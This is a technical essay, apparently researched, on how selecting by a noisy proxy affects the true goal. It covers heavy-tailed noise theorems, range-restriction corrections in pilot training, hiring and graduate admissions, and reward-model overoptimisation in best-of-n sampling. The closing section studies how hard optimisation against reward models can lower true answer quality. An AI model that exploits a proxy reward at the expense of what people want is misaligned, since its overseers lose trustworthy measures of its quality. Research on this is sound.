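| Selected fraction α | ρ_α, exponential | Average goal, exponential | ρ_α, power law | Average goal, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.86 | −0.23 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.86 | −0.17 | 0.78 |
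| 0.1% | 0 | 0.86 | −0.11 | 0.68 |
| one in a million | 0 | 0.86 | −0.02 | 0.54 |

With power-law noise, the average goal value of the selected cases peaks at the top 13%, then falls back toward 0.5, the population average, as selection gets stricter. At very high cut-offs, every case needs an enormous amount of noise to pass, and a difference of 1 in the goal value hardly affects the chance of getting that much noise.

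The correlation turns negative earlier, at about the top 25%, but stricter selection keeps improving the average goal until the top 13%. The average improves because raising the cut-off removes the cases just above it, which are the worst of those selected. The correlation depends more heavily on the few extreme scores, which come mostly from noise.

Theorem 3 describes the far tail. With the variance of the goal corrected, it becomes

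ρ_α ~ −α^(1/(k−1)) / ((k − 2)ε)

The published version has an extra √12 in the denominator. After turning negative, the correlation rises back to zero because the spread of M keeps growing while the goal stays between 0 and 1.

Theorem 4 concerns the cut-off m = 1 + η for proxies that are almost perfect to begin with. As ε approaches zero, the correlation at this cut-off does not approach 1. It tends to −1/(k − 2) if k is above 4, and to −√((k − 3)/(2(k − 2))) if k is between 3 and 4. The most negative values, near −1/2, occur when k is close to 4. For a proxy with ρ = 0.99 and k = 5, the cut-off selects about the top 2.9%, and the correlation among them is −0.30. Their average goal is 0.96, however, so at this point the proxy has become useless for ranking the selected cases but has still found very good ones. (The theorem's formula for the selected fraction has its ratio upside down; Lemma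 24 in the appendix has it the right way up.)

### The warning about small fractions

El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn, based on these results, that when the noise has thicker tails than a normal distribution, selecting a fraction smaller than about ε can be counterproductive. By this rule, the smallest fraction one should select is the top 49% when ρ = 0.9 and the top 14% when ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

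The warning does not apply to Gaussian noise, for which the average goal value rises at every cut-off. Theorem 2 also leads to a different limit in that case.

Even for power-law noise, the rule only roughly predicts where harder selection starts to lower the average goal. In the table above, the average goal peaks at the top 13%, while the rule predicts the top 49%. In another of their examples, the goal also has a power-law tail and ε is 1/256, but the harmful effect appears only at around the top one in 4 million. They leave open whether stopping near ε is a robust rule.

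### A goal with a heavy tail of its own

If both goal and noise follow power laws, a very high proxy value usually comes from one extreme draw rather than two moderately large ones. The outcome then depends on whether the goal or the noise is more likely to produce that extreme draw. Theorem 5 assumes the goal has a density proportional to g^(−γ), so a smaller exponent γ (gamma) means a heavier tail.

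| Exponents of goal (γ) and noise (k) | Correlation as the cut-off rises | Expected goal as the cut-off rises |
|---|---|---|
| γ < k | approaches 1 | grows in proportion to m |
| k < γ < k + 1 | falls to zero from above | grows without limit, but more slowly |
| γ > k + 1 | falls to zero from below | returns to its unselected mean |

In the first row, extreme scores come almost entirely from extreme values of the goal, and selection makes the proxy better. This may be the case for a funder whose projects differ enormously in value and whose errors are small by comparison.

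The middle row corrects the published theorem, which gives a negative correlation whenever γ exceeds k. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the constant C in the theorem's formula as positive, but C is negative when γ is less than k + 1, which makes the correlation positive. Their appendix also shows the expected goal growing in this range.

At a high cut-off m, the share of selected cases whose high scores come from the goal is roughly proportional to m^(k−γ). Each of these cases has a goal value of about m or more, so together they add about m^(1+k−γ) to the average. This contribution grows with m if γ is less than k + 1 and vanishes if γ is greater, which is why the boundary is at k + 1. A few cases with very high goal values can therefore keep the average rising even though noise explains most of the top scores.

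### Two general theorems

Thomas and Kwa proved in 2023 that the same division holds for many other distributions. The proofs are in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to their post, and Kwa and colleagues published them again in 2024. Both of their theorems assume that noise and goal are independent and that the goal has a finite mean.

The theorem for heavy-tailed noise has two further conditions:

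- The noise is *subexponential*. If we add two independent draws of it, the chance that the sum exceeds a very high value is about twice the chance that a single draw does, because one extreme draw is the likeliest explanation. Power laws and log-normal distributions have this property.
- The goal's tail is lighter than the noise's by more than a linear factor. Formally, for some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ · P(G > t)/P(ξ > t) goes to zero as t rises.

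Under these conditions, the expected goal approaches its mean without selection as the cut-off rises. For two power laws, the second condition is exactly γ > k + 1.

The proof divides the selected cases by the value of their goal:

1. For goals of ordinary size, the noise tail is so flat that all cases have nearly the same chance of selection. Selection hardly changes their distribution.
2. Very low goals were rare before selection, and they need even more noise than the rest.
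3. A fairly high goal combined with fairly high noise is much less likely than one extreme noise value.
4. A goal close to the cut-off could raise the average a great deal, but the second condition makes such goals too rare to matter.

The theorem for light-tailed noise requires that P(ξ > t + 1)/P(ξ > t) go to zero as t grows, which means that noise above a high t is very unlikely to exceed t + 1. Under this condition, the expected value of an unbounded goal rises without limit as the cut-off rises. To prove this, we pick any level c and compare cases whose goal is below c with cases whose goal is above c + 1. The second group needs at least one unit less noise to pass the cut-off, so as the cut-off rises, it outnumbers the first by a factor that grows without limit. The average goal among the selected cases therefore eventually exceeds c, however high c is.

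Neither theorem covers exponential noise. It is not subexponential, and its ratio P(ξ > t + 1)/P(ξ > t) stays at e^(−1/s). This is why, as selection gets stronger, the mean of a normal goal levels off at a finite value above its unselected mean.

The heavy-tail theorem also helps with a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve. For a uniform goal and log-normal noise, their numerical calculations show the expected goal rising, falling and then rising to a new high, though they warn that the calculations may be unreliable. Because log-normal noise is subexponential and the goal is bounded, the theorem implies that the expected goal eventually returns to 0.5. The second rise is therefore either temporary or a numerical error.

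Thomas and Kwa call a return to the unselected mean "catastrophic Goodhart". The name overstates the result, because selection can do worse on average than no selection only if the noise depends on the goal. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves this by showing that, when the noise is independent, selection at any fixed value of the noise removes only the cases with the lowest goal values, which cannot lower the average. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples with independent noise, over-optimisation is harmful only compared with a lower cut-off.

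### Noise that depends on the goal

The conclusion of the light-tail theorem can fail when the noise depends on the goal, even if the noise is light-tailed and has mean zero at every value of the goal. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. The goal is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise is normal with variance 4 if the goal is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise.

They state that the expected goal tends to 0 as the cut-off rises. In fact it tends to 1:

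1. Above a cut-off m > 1, a selected case either has a goal of at least m and no noise, or has a goal between −1 and 1 and noise of at least m − g.
2. The chance of the former shrinks roughly like e^(−m²/2), and the chance of the latter roughly like e^(−(m−1)²/8). At high cut-offs, almost all selected cases therefore have goals between −1 and 1.
3. Within that range, the chance of enough noise is proportional to about e^(−(m−g)²/8). Expanding the square gives a factor e^(mg/4), which favours higher goals more and more strongly as m rises.
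4. The selected cases therefore crowd toward the top of the range, and their average goal tends to 1.

The average goal approaches 1 slowly as m grows. Numerical integration gives 0.32 at m = 4 (the top 1.8%), 0.57 at m = 10 (about one in 2.3 million), and 0.77 at m = 20. The limit would be 0 if the noise for goals between −1 and 1 were heavy-tailed, because selection would then leave the distribution of goals in that range almost unchanged.

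If every case had noise of variance 4, the same two fractions would have average goals of about 1.1 and 2.3, and the average would rise without limit. Removing the noise from the best cases, as the counterexample does, makes the proxy more accurate but caps the average goal at 1, because excellent cases can no longer get the positive noise they need to score as high as mediocre cases with large positive noise.

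Selection can also be harmful when the noise depends on the goal. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describes a goal with density ½e^(−|g|), which is symmetric around zero. Cases with a positive goal have no noise. For cases with a negative goal, the noise is either g² − g or −(g² − g) with equal probability, so half of them have a proxy of g². The noise has mean zero at every value of the goal, and the proxy's initial correlation with the goal is 0.31. However, to reach a cut-off of 9, a case with a positive goal needs a goal of at least 9, while a case with a negative goal needs only a goal of −3 or lower and positive noise. The selected cases make up 1.3% of the population and have an average goal of −3.9. As the cut-off m rises, this average falls roughly like −√m.

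In that example, the noise varies more as the goal gets worse. Theorem 6 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows that the harm can occur even when the variance is constant. Their goal G is never positive, and −G is exponential with mean 1. At every value g of the goal, the noise has mean zero and variance ε², but its power-law tail has exponent 4 + 1/(1 − g). The exponent is 5 for the best cases and approaches 4 for the worst, so the worst cases have slightly heavier tails. This small difference is enough to send the expected goal of the selected cases to minus infinity as the cut-off rises.

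The typical goal of selected cases falls extremely slowly as the cut-off m rises. The density of selected cases at goal g is roughly proportional to e^g · m^(−1/(1−g)), which is largest near g = 1 − √(ln m). A typical goal of −9 would require a cut-off of around 10⁴³. The theorem shows what is possible in principle, and the coin-flip example shows that harm can also come early.

Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case of strong Goodhart, in which selection drives the goal to its minimum of zero. The goal is exponential with mean 1, and the noise has a power-law tail with exponent k, but large noise occurs mainly when the goal is low. At a high cut-off m, nearly every selected case is there because of noise, and the expected goal is about (η/m)^(k−1). If η is small, the noise is small too, so the proxy can be almost perfectly correlated with the goal before selection. With jointly normal variables,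 selecting on such a proxy never harms the goal.

They conclude that, for equal cut-offs, a lighter tail makes the effect worse, because the expected goal falls faster with m when k is larger. But (η/m)^(k−1) is also approximately the fraction of cases that reach the cut-off, so if we select a fraction α, the expected goal is about α for any k. If the cut-off is high enough for the formula to hold, the top 1% have an average goal of about 0.01.

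Dependence can help as well. Suppose we take the normal goal and noise of the Gaussian model and multiply both by the same random factor, chosen so that each follows a Student's t distribution with ν (nu) degrees of freedom. Both now have power-law tails, and a case with an extreme goal tends to have extreme noise too. The regression slope stays at ρ² for every value of the proxy, so the expected goal rises without limit. The correlation after selection does not vanish either. It tends to

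1/√(1 + (ν − 1)ε²)

With ν = 5, this limit is 0.72 for the very good proxy and 0.28 for the mediocre one. Independent noise with equally heavy tails would give very different results, so the tail of the noise alone is not enough to predict the effect of selection.

### How plausible independence is

The most serious objection to the theorems is that strong optimisation makes independence between the error and the true goal implausible. People choose a proxy because it works in ordinary circumstances, and a strong search can move outside those circumstances. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but a search for the largest possible number of smiling faces might fill the world with lifeless copies of faces, and their number would not indicate happiness. The error then results from how the search achieved its result, and it does not behave like random noise. Manheim and Garrabrant call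 this the extremal form of Goodhart's law. If it is the usual case, advice to look for proxies with light-tailed errors has little practical value.

Thomas and Kwa accept that real errors violate the independence assumption, and they consider the extremal form more important overall. They reply that they wanted to study the regressional form, which led naturally to assuming independence, and that others had already shown how optimising one goal can damage another. They found it interesting that selection can fail even if the error is independent of the goal.

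This reply is a better defense of the heavy-tail theorem than of the light-tail one. The heavy-tail theorem demonstrates a failure, and that result holds even if other failures are more common. But the counterexample shows that the light-tail theorem's guarantee can fail when the noise depends on the goal. So evidence of light tails, such as Kwa and colleagues found in the scores of two open reward models, is not enough to show that harder selection is safe.

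In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, an algorithm recommends content to a user for 100 rounds, and the user's taste drifts toward what they have already seen. The designer's measure of satisfaction underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. Under the Gaussian model, the top-scoring version's expected true satisfaction would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. In the simulation, that version scored 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on true satisfaction, while the best available version would have reached 56,539.

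## Evidence from tests, hiring and admissions

Psychologists can rarely check how well a test predicts performance among all applicants, because they usually have performance data only for those admitted. They therefore use Pearson's 1903 formula to estimate the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those admitted. Researchers can test the formula on the few data sets where both correlations are known.

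### Correcting for direct selection

Selection is *direct* when an office admits people by their scores on the same test it wants to evaluate. Psychologists call the standard correction for this situation Thorndike's Case 2. The name comes from a list of cases in a 1947 report on research in the US Army Air Forces, edited by the psychologist Robert Thorndike (Thorndike, in *Research Problems and Techniques*). In Case 2, the analyst knows how much selection has reduced the spread of the test scores. In Case 3, the office selected on some third variable. Case 2 uses Pearson's formula,

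ρ = ρ_α / √(ρ_α² + v(1 − ρ_α²))

where v is the share of the test's variance that remains after selection.

Suppose the university in the earlier example has admitted its 1,000 students and finds a correlation of 0.18 between their test scores and their performance. It also knows that the standard deviation of the scores was 100 among all applicants and is 31 among those admitted, so v is about 0.097.

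1. The square of the observed correlation is 0.032, which leaves 0.968.
2. Multiplying 0.968 by v gives 0.094, and adding 0.032 gives 0.126.
3. The square root of 0.126 is 0.355, and 0.18/0.355 is 0.51.

The true value for this test is 0.50, and the difference is due to rounding.

Like the formula for ρ_α, the correction assumes a straight-line relationship and equal scatter around the line. *Tool for Studying the Effects of Range Restriction in Correlation Coefficient Estimation* (Jackson and Ree, 1990) proves that these assumptions are sufficient.

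The formula assumes that the slope and scatter observed among the admitted top 1% also hold for everyone the university didn't admit. The corrected correlation will be too low if the slope is steeper among weaker applicants, and too high if their scatter is wider. Data on the admitted students alone cannot rule out either problem.

The correction also magnifies chance errors. With 1,000 students, the observed correlation typically differs from the true one by about 0.03. An observed correlation of 0.15 instead of 0.18 would be corrected to 0.44, and one of 0.21 would be corrected to 0.57. With only 100 students from the top 1%, the typical error is 0.1, and the corrected value could easily be from 0.25 to 0.68.

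Stricter selection makes corrected correlations less precise, even if the selected group stays the same size. Allen and Dunbar measured this effect in *Standard Errors of Correlations Adjusted for Incidental Selection*, using simulations of selection on a third variable. In one set, the true correlation was 0.25 and each selected group had 100 members. The corrected correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.1 when the simulation kept 90% or 50% of the original cases, and 0.18 when it kept only 10%.

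### Two college entrance tests

*Direct Selection* checks the formula on 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests. The correlation between their total scores was 0.66. Among those who scored above 1,200 out of 1,600 on the SAT, it was 0.43. The standard deviation of this group's SAT scores was 51% of the full group's.

The correction gives 0.68 from these figures, close to the true 0.66. Conversely, the formula for ρ_α uses the true 0.66 to predict a correlation of 0.41 among the high scorers. The ACT is not a goal in the model's sense, but the example shows that the formula can be accurate for real scores.

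The result is less clear when selection is indirect. *Indirect Selection*, the next chapter of the same textbook, uses the same people but keeps only those who scored above 600 on the verbal part of the SAT. It then looks at the correlation between the mathematical part and the ACT, which falls from 0.61 to 0.49. The chapter tries two corrections:

- If verbal selection narrows the range of ACT scores only by narrowing the range of mathematical scores, the corrected value is 0.57.
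- If verbal scores also have their own relationship with the ACT, a different formula gives 0.69.

The second assumption is more plausible because the ACT also tests English and reading, but it gives a result further from the true 0.61. Both corrected values are closer to the true value than the uncorrected one. An analyst without the full data would not know whether the correction was too large or too small.

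### Pilots admitted without selection

The best-known check comes from pilot training in the Second World War. The Army Air Forces combined each candidate's aptitude test results into a *stanine*, a score from 1 to 9. They normally sent only men with high stanines to pilot training, so nobody could see how the others would have done. According to DuBois (1947), in *The Classification Program*, Colonel John Flanagan started a project to find out. The Air Forces tested a group of men and sent them all into training, whatever their results.

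Thorndike's report compares the full group of 1,036 men with the 136 who would have met the strict standards used at the end of the war. To qualify, a man had to pass a preliminary examination and reach a pilot stanine of 7. The table shows each measure's correlation with completing the training.

| Measure | All 1,036 men | The 136 who would have qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | 0.64 | 0.18 |
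| Mechanical principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| General information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Complex coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Instrument comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Finger dexterity | 0.18 | 0.00 |

If we treat the two requirements as a single cut-off on a normally distributed stanine, the qualified men are the top 13%. The cut-off is z = 1.12 and the remaining variance v is 0.19, so the Gaussian formula predicts that the correlation for the stanine falls from 0.64 to 0.34. The observed value was 0.18, so the formula accounts for most of the decline.

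Chance could account for the rest. Each man either graduated or did not, so the psychologists used a *biserial* correlation, which assumes that skill is normally distributed and that those above a cutoff pass. In a group of 136, this correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so the gap between 0.34 and 0.18 is about one and a half standard errors. The biserial method also introduces its own error because, as Thorndike points out, if flying skill is normally distributed among all applicants, it cannot also be normally distributed among those selected by a valid test.

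The same data show how unreliable the correction can be in a small group. If the Air Forces had only had results for the 136 qualified men, whose observed correlation was 0.18, the formula would have given an estimate of 0.39 for the whole group, far below the actual 0.64. A chance error of 0.1 in the observed correlation would move this estimate down to 0.18 or up to 0.56.

Selection also changed how the individual tests ranked as predictors. In the full group, complex coordination predicted success better than arithmetic reasoning. Among the qualified men, complex coordination appeared useless, while arithmetic reasoning was still somewhat predictive. A psychologist who saw only those men might have dropped the better test. Thorndike notes that correlations fell by about 0.30 on average for the tests that counted toward the pilot stanine, and by about 0.15 for the others. This pattern is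 expected when people are selected on a total score, because selection reduces variation most in the tests that contribute to the total and makes their scores offset each other. He cautions that the exact figures mean little in such a small group.

DuBois describes a less extreme comparison between two groups of combat veterans who later trained as pilots. The stanines generally predicted success better among the 126 officers than among the 202 enlisted men. The officers' scores varied more, which DuBois thinks partly explains the difference.

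A low correlation can also come from a poor measure of the outcome. Among new bombardier trainees, the bombardier stanine correlated only 0.06 to 0.09 with bombing accuracy, measured by the average distance between bombs and target. Thorndike's report shows that this measure was very unreliable. A bombardier's accuracy on some missions hardly predicted his accuracy on others, with a median correlation of 0.08 across a series of estimates. One reason was that the result depended as much on the pilot as on the bombardier. Even a perfect test of bombing skill would have correlated weakly with such a measure, and correcting for selection does not solve this problem.

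### Simulations with military records

Later Air Force researchers corrected for selection on several tests at once, which could change the correlations greatly. In one sample, Jackson and Ree corrected the correlations between each of the ten parts of the enlistment test and a test of job performance. One rose from 0.04 to 0.49 and another from 0.14 to 0.60. Nobody knew the true correlations, so the sample could not show whether the corrections were right.

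In *On the Effect of Range Restriction on Correlation Coefficient Estimation*, Jackson and Ree (1992) treated 3,930 records of enlisted personnel as the full set of applicants, so they knew the true correlations. Each record had ten test scores and a measure of performance. They then used a computer to draw samples of 100 people who met certain minimum scores, and compared the correlations in these samples with those in all 3,930 records.

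The table shows the two most extreme cases, each averaged over 100 samples.

| Selection rule | Share kept | True correlation | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum totals on three groups of tests | 22.5% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Minimum total on all ten tests | 50% | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

In the first case, the correction removed about two thirds of the error. In the second, it replaced an underestimate with an overestimate of about the same size. Jackson and Ree report that the first case was more typical. In every case they tried, the uncorrected value was too low and the corrected one too high, but the uncorrected error was usually two or three times as large. They conclude that one should always use the corrected value.

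The overestimates suggest that the real records did not fully satisfy the two assumptions. When Jackson and Ree earlier simulated normally distributed scores, the correction gave values that were very slightly too low. The overestimates also made the calculated margins of error for the real records unreliable. Intervals that should have contained the true correlation in 90% of samples contained it in 94% in the first case but only 73% in the second.

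The correction can fail badly when selection depends on something the analyst does not know about, such as a recruiter's impression of a candidate. Jackson and Ree simulated this with a known test and a hidden one, each with a cut-off at its average, and applied the correction as if only the known test had a cut-off.

| True correlation of known test with performance | Correlation of the two tests | Correlation of hidden test with performance | Corrected estimate |
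|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0 | about 0.68 |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.8 | about 0.17 |

When they removed the hidden cut-off and raised the known one to keep the same share of people, the estimates were close to the true values. The hidden test had therefore caused the errors, making the estimate too high in one example and too low in the other. An analyst who only suspects a hidden influence thus does not know which way to adjust.

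Jackson and Ree chose both examples to produce dramatic results. When they used correlations from actual Air Force data, the hidden test lowered the estimate only from 0.71 to 0.68. They did not know how often large errors occur in practice.

### The dispute over hiring tests

Research on hiring faces the same difficulty on a much larger scale. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review of 85 years of studies, concluded that general mental ability is the most valid predictor of performance for people without previous experience in a job. The estimates behind this conclusion included corrections for range restriction.

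Many of the underlying studies tested people who already had the job. Their employers had often hired them on the basis of interviews or qualifications, not the test under study. The range of test scores then shrinks only to the extent that the test correlates with whatever the employer used. *Indirect Selection* gives the remaining variance of the test as

1 − r²(1 − v)

where r is the correlation between the test and the employer's own measure before selection, and v is the remaining variance of that measure.

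Suppose an employer hires the top 10% of applicants by interview, so v is 0.169. A researcher later gives the employees an ability test and finds a correlation of 0.30 between their scores and their performance. The next table shows the corrected correlation under three assumptions, with the interview related to performance only through the test in all three cases.

| Correlation of interview and test | Remaining standard deviation of test scores | Corrected correlation |
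|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 0.42 |
| 1 (direct selection on the test) | 41% | 0.61 |

A researcher who treats this as direct selection on the test would report 0.61 when the right answer might be 0.33.

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens argued that errors of this kind were common. They criticised estimating the typical amount of range restriction from some studies and applying it to all of them. In their view, studies of current employees usually need little correction, and researchers should not correct at all without a sound estimate of the restriction. Most of their revised validity estimates were 0.10 to 0.20 lower, although some of the changes also reflect newer data.

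| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| General mental ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, moved to first place.

In a 2023 reply, In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth objected to the advice against correcting studies of current employees, arguing that range restriction in such studies can be large enough to matter. Sackett and his colleagues answered that a correction still needs a credible estimate of how much restriction there was.

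Both sides accept the algebra but disagree about how strongly employers' earlier decisions correlated with the tests, which most of the original studies did not record. Applying a large correction to every study will overstate validity in many of them, but making no correction will understate it wherever employers selected on something close to the test. The lower figures are therefore better supported as a cautious estimate than as the true correlation among applicants.

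### Graduate admissions

Doctoral programmes in the United States have long used the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which include verbal, quantitative and subject tests. Critics often cite the weak relationship between GRE scores and success among enrolled students.

In 2019, Miller and colleagues published *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups but fail to predict doctoral completion*, which analysed about one in eight of the students who entered American physics doctorates between 2000 and 2010. Scores on the physics and verbal tests did not significantly predict who would finish. Quantitative scores were a significant predictor in two of the four statistical models, but among American students, completion rates at the 10th and 90th percentiles of quantitative scores differed by less than 10%. Miller and colleagues also warned that relying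 heavily on the scores excludes applicants from underrepresented groups.

The physicist Michael Weissman argued in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2020) that range restriction had weakened the relationship between GRE scores and getting a PhD and made it harder to detect, and that Miller and colleagues had treated non-significant results as evidence of no effect. He also criticised them for comparing students within groups of similarly ranked programmes. A student with low scores who gets into a highly ranked programme probably has other strengths, such as research experience. These strengths offset the low scores within that programme, as in Berkson's paradox, so the test appears less useful than it is.

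Miller and colleagues replied that the result for the physics test hardly changed when they stopped grouping programmes by rank. They also reported that range restriction was only a minor problem for the quantitative test and not a problem for the physics and verbal tests.

Their reply weakens the objection about rank but does not address the effect of admission itself. Even if enrolled students have a wide range of scores, those with low scores got in because a committee saw other strengths in their applications that offset the scores. The wide range may even show that the committee gave a lot of weight to qualities that the data set does not contain.

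The low correlation among enrolled students is the right one to use when a department wants to know which of its current students are likely to finish, and it means that their GRE scores help little with that prediction. To decide whether to require the GRE from applicants, the department needs to know how well scores would predict completion among all applicants. Measuring that directly would require a group admitted without regard to scores, as in the pilot study.

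## Evidence from reward models in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers can run the equivalent of the wartime pilot study at little cost, because a language model can write thousands of answers to one question. If researchers can establish how good each answer is, they can compare the proxy with the goal before selection and at any cut-off. The results broadly fit the Gaussian model when selection is mild, but under harder selection the true quality of the chosen answers sometimes falls, which independent Gaussian noise cannot produce.

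### Reward models and best-of-n sampling

A *reward model* is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers usually train it on comparisons in which people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model learns to give that answer a higher score. The score is the proxy M, and the quality people want is the goal G.

Developers can use a reward model's scores to retrain the language model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. They can also leave the language model unchanged and use *best-of-n sampling*, in which it writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score.

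Best-of-n sampling is almost exactly the kind of selection the Gaussian model describes. The population is all the answers the language model might give to a prompt, and taking the best of n is roughly the same as keeping the top fraction 1/n. The language model writes its answers before they are scored, so the scores cannot affect what it writes.

### What the Gaussian model predicts

If score and goal are jointly normal with correlation ρ, an answer's expected goal value, in standard units, is ρ times its standardised score. The highest-scoring of n answers therefore has an average goal value of exactly ρaₙ, where aₙ is the mean of the largest of n independent standard normal values. For large n, this is close to ρ√(2 ln n).

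Researchers usually plot results against the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. It is the average, over the chosen answers, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection has raised their probability. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

1. For each possible answer, let u be the share of answers that score lower. Before selection, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
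2. An answer at u wins if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, so the winner's u has density nuⁿ⁻¹.
3. The average logarithm of this density among winners is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| Answers n | KL | Goal when selecting on G itself, aₙ | Goal at ρ = 0.9 | Goal at ρ = 0.5 | aₙ/√KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.30 |
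| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.62 | 1.33 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 1.93 | 1.34 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.27 | 3.84 | 2.14 | 1.35 |

The last column hardly changes, so a plot of the average goal against √KL should be almost a straight line with a slope of about 1.33ρ, and the average goal should never fall.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if the goal is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no way of choosing answers with a KL divergence of K from the original distribution can raise the goal's average by more than σ√(2K). When one answer is picked from 1,000, the limit is 3.44 standard deviations. Selecting on the goal itself achieves 3.24, which is close to the best that any method could do at that KL divergence.

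### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic test of this prediction in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They called its score the *gold* reward and treated it as the goal. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. They then selected answers by proxy score and recorded the gold reward of the selected answers.

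For best-of-n sampling, the average gold reward followed the curve

R = d(a − bd), where d = √KL

Here a and b are positive numbers fitted to each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000, and the results confirmed it. Predicting new data is a stronger test of the formula than fitting data they already had.

The first term, ad, is the straight line of the Gaussian model. The second term bends the curve down. The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where the average gain is half of what the first term alone would give. If the curve continued, the gold reward would return to its starting level at twice that distance and then fall below it. Independent noise of any kind can't push the gold reward below its starting level.

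In an appendix, Gao and colleagues prove that the expected gold reward rises linearly with the proxy score under independent normal noise, and approximately linearly under other noise that is small and bounded. They therefore conclude that the downturn requires either a different noise distribution or a different form of Goodhart's law. They mainly suspect the extremal form, because hard selection leads to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

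They interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and a as the regressional form, and b as mostly the extremal form. The first interpretation depends on the proxy's units, because correcting the proxy for the optimizer's curse would remove the difference.

Larger reward models had a smaller b. More training data also generally improved the gold reward, but the proxies learned little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Making the language model larger hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaked.

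Under reinforcement learning, gold reward also rose and then fell, but the same effect required a much larger KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods gave similar curves. This supports using a cut-off to represent other kinds of optimisation, at least approximately.

These results are averages, and the gold reward for a single prompt can vary erratically as the number of answers grows. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100, it was a confused sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which had a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model scored the potholes answer above "A sponge",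 so it was itself an imperfect measure of answer quality. The experiment measures the gap between two reward models, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the gap between the gold reward and what people want.

### A larger version with newer models

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and found the n at which the average gold reward peaked.

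The height of the peak grew roughly as √(ln C), where C is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height, compared with 80% for √C and 57% for C. The experiment could not clearly distinguish it from ln C, which explained 99.0% and fitted the smallest proxy slightly better when the labels were noisy. Under either formula, adding comparisons raises the peak very slowly.

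The proposed explanation assumes a large set of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed. C comparisons can involve at most 2C of these answers, and the comparisons give no information about the rest. The gain therefore cannot exceed the gain from picking the best relevant answer among those 2C. This upper bound grows as √(ln C), and noise in the labels does not change its form.

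The model explains the height of the peak better than the fall after it. To show that a selector can nearly reach the limit, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the expected gold reward given all the comparisons. Selecting harder on such a proxy never lowers the average gold reward. If selecting harder on a real reward model does lower it, that reward model must have errors that the ideal proxy lacks.

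### Measuring the tails of reward models

Heavy-tailed errors could explain a downturn even if they were independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They could not observe the errors directly, so they examined the scores, which would normally be heavy-tailed if the errors were.

They collected scores in two ways:

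- They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process.
- They gave Starling 16,000 short texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

Kwa and colleagues compared the reward models' scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which estimates how heavy a tail is from the largest values. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution and gave an ambiguous result. Kwa and colleagues give this result less weight because random tokens are a poor substitute for a language model's real answers.

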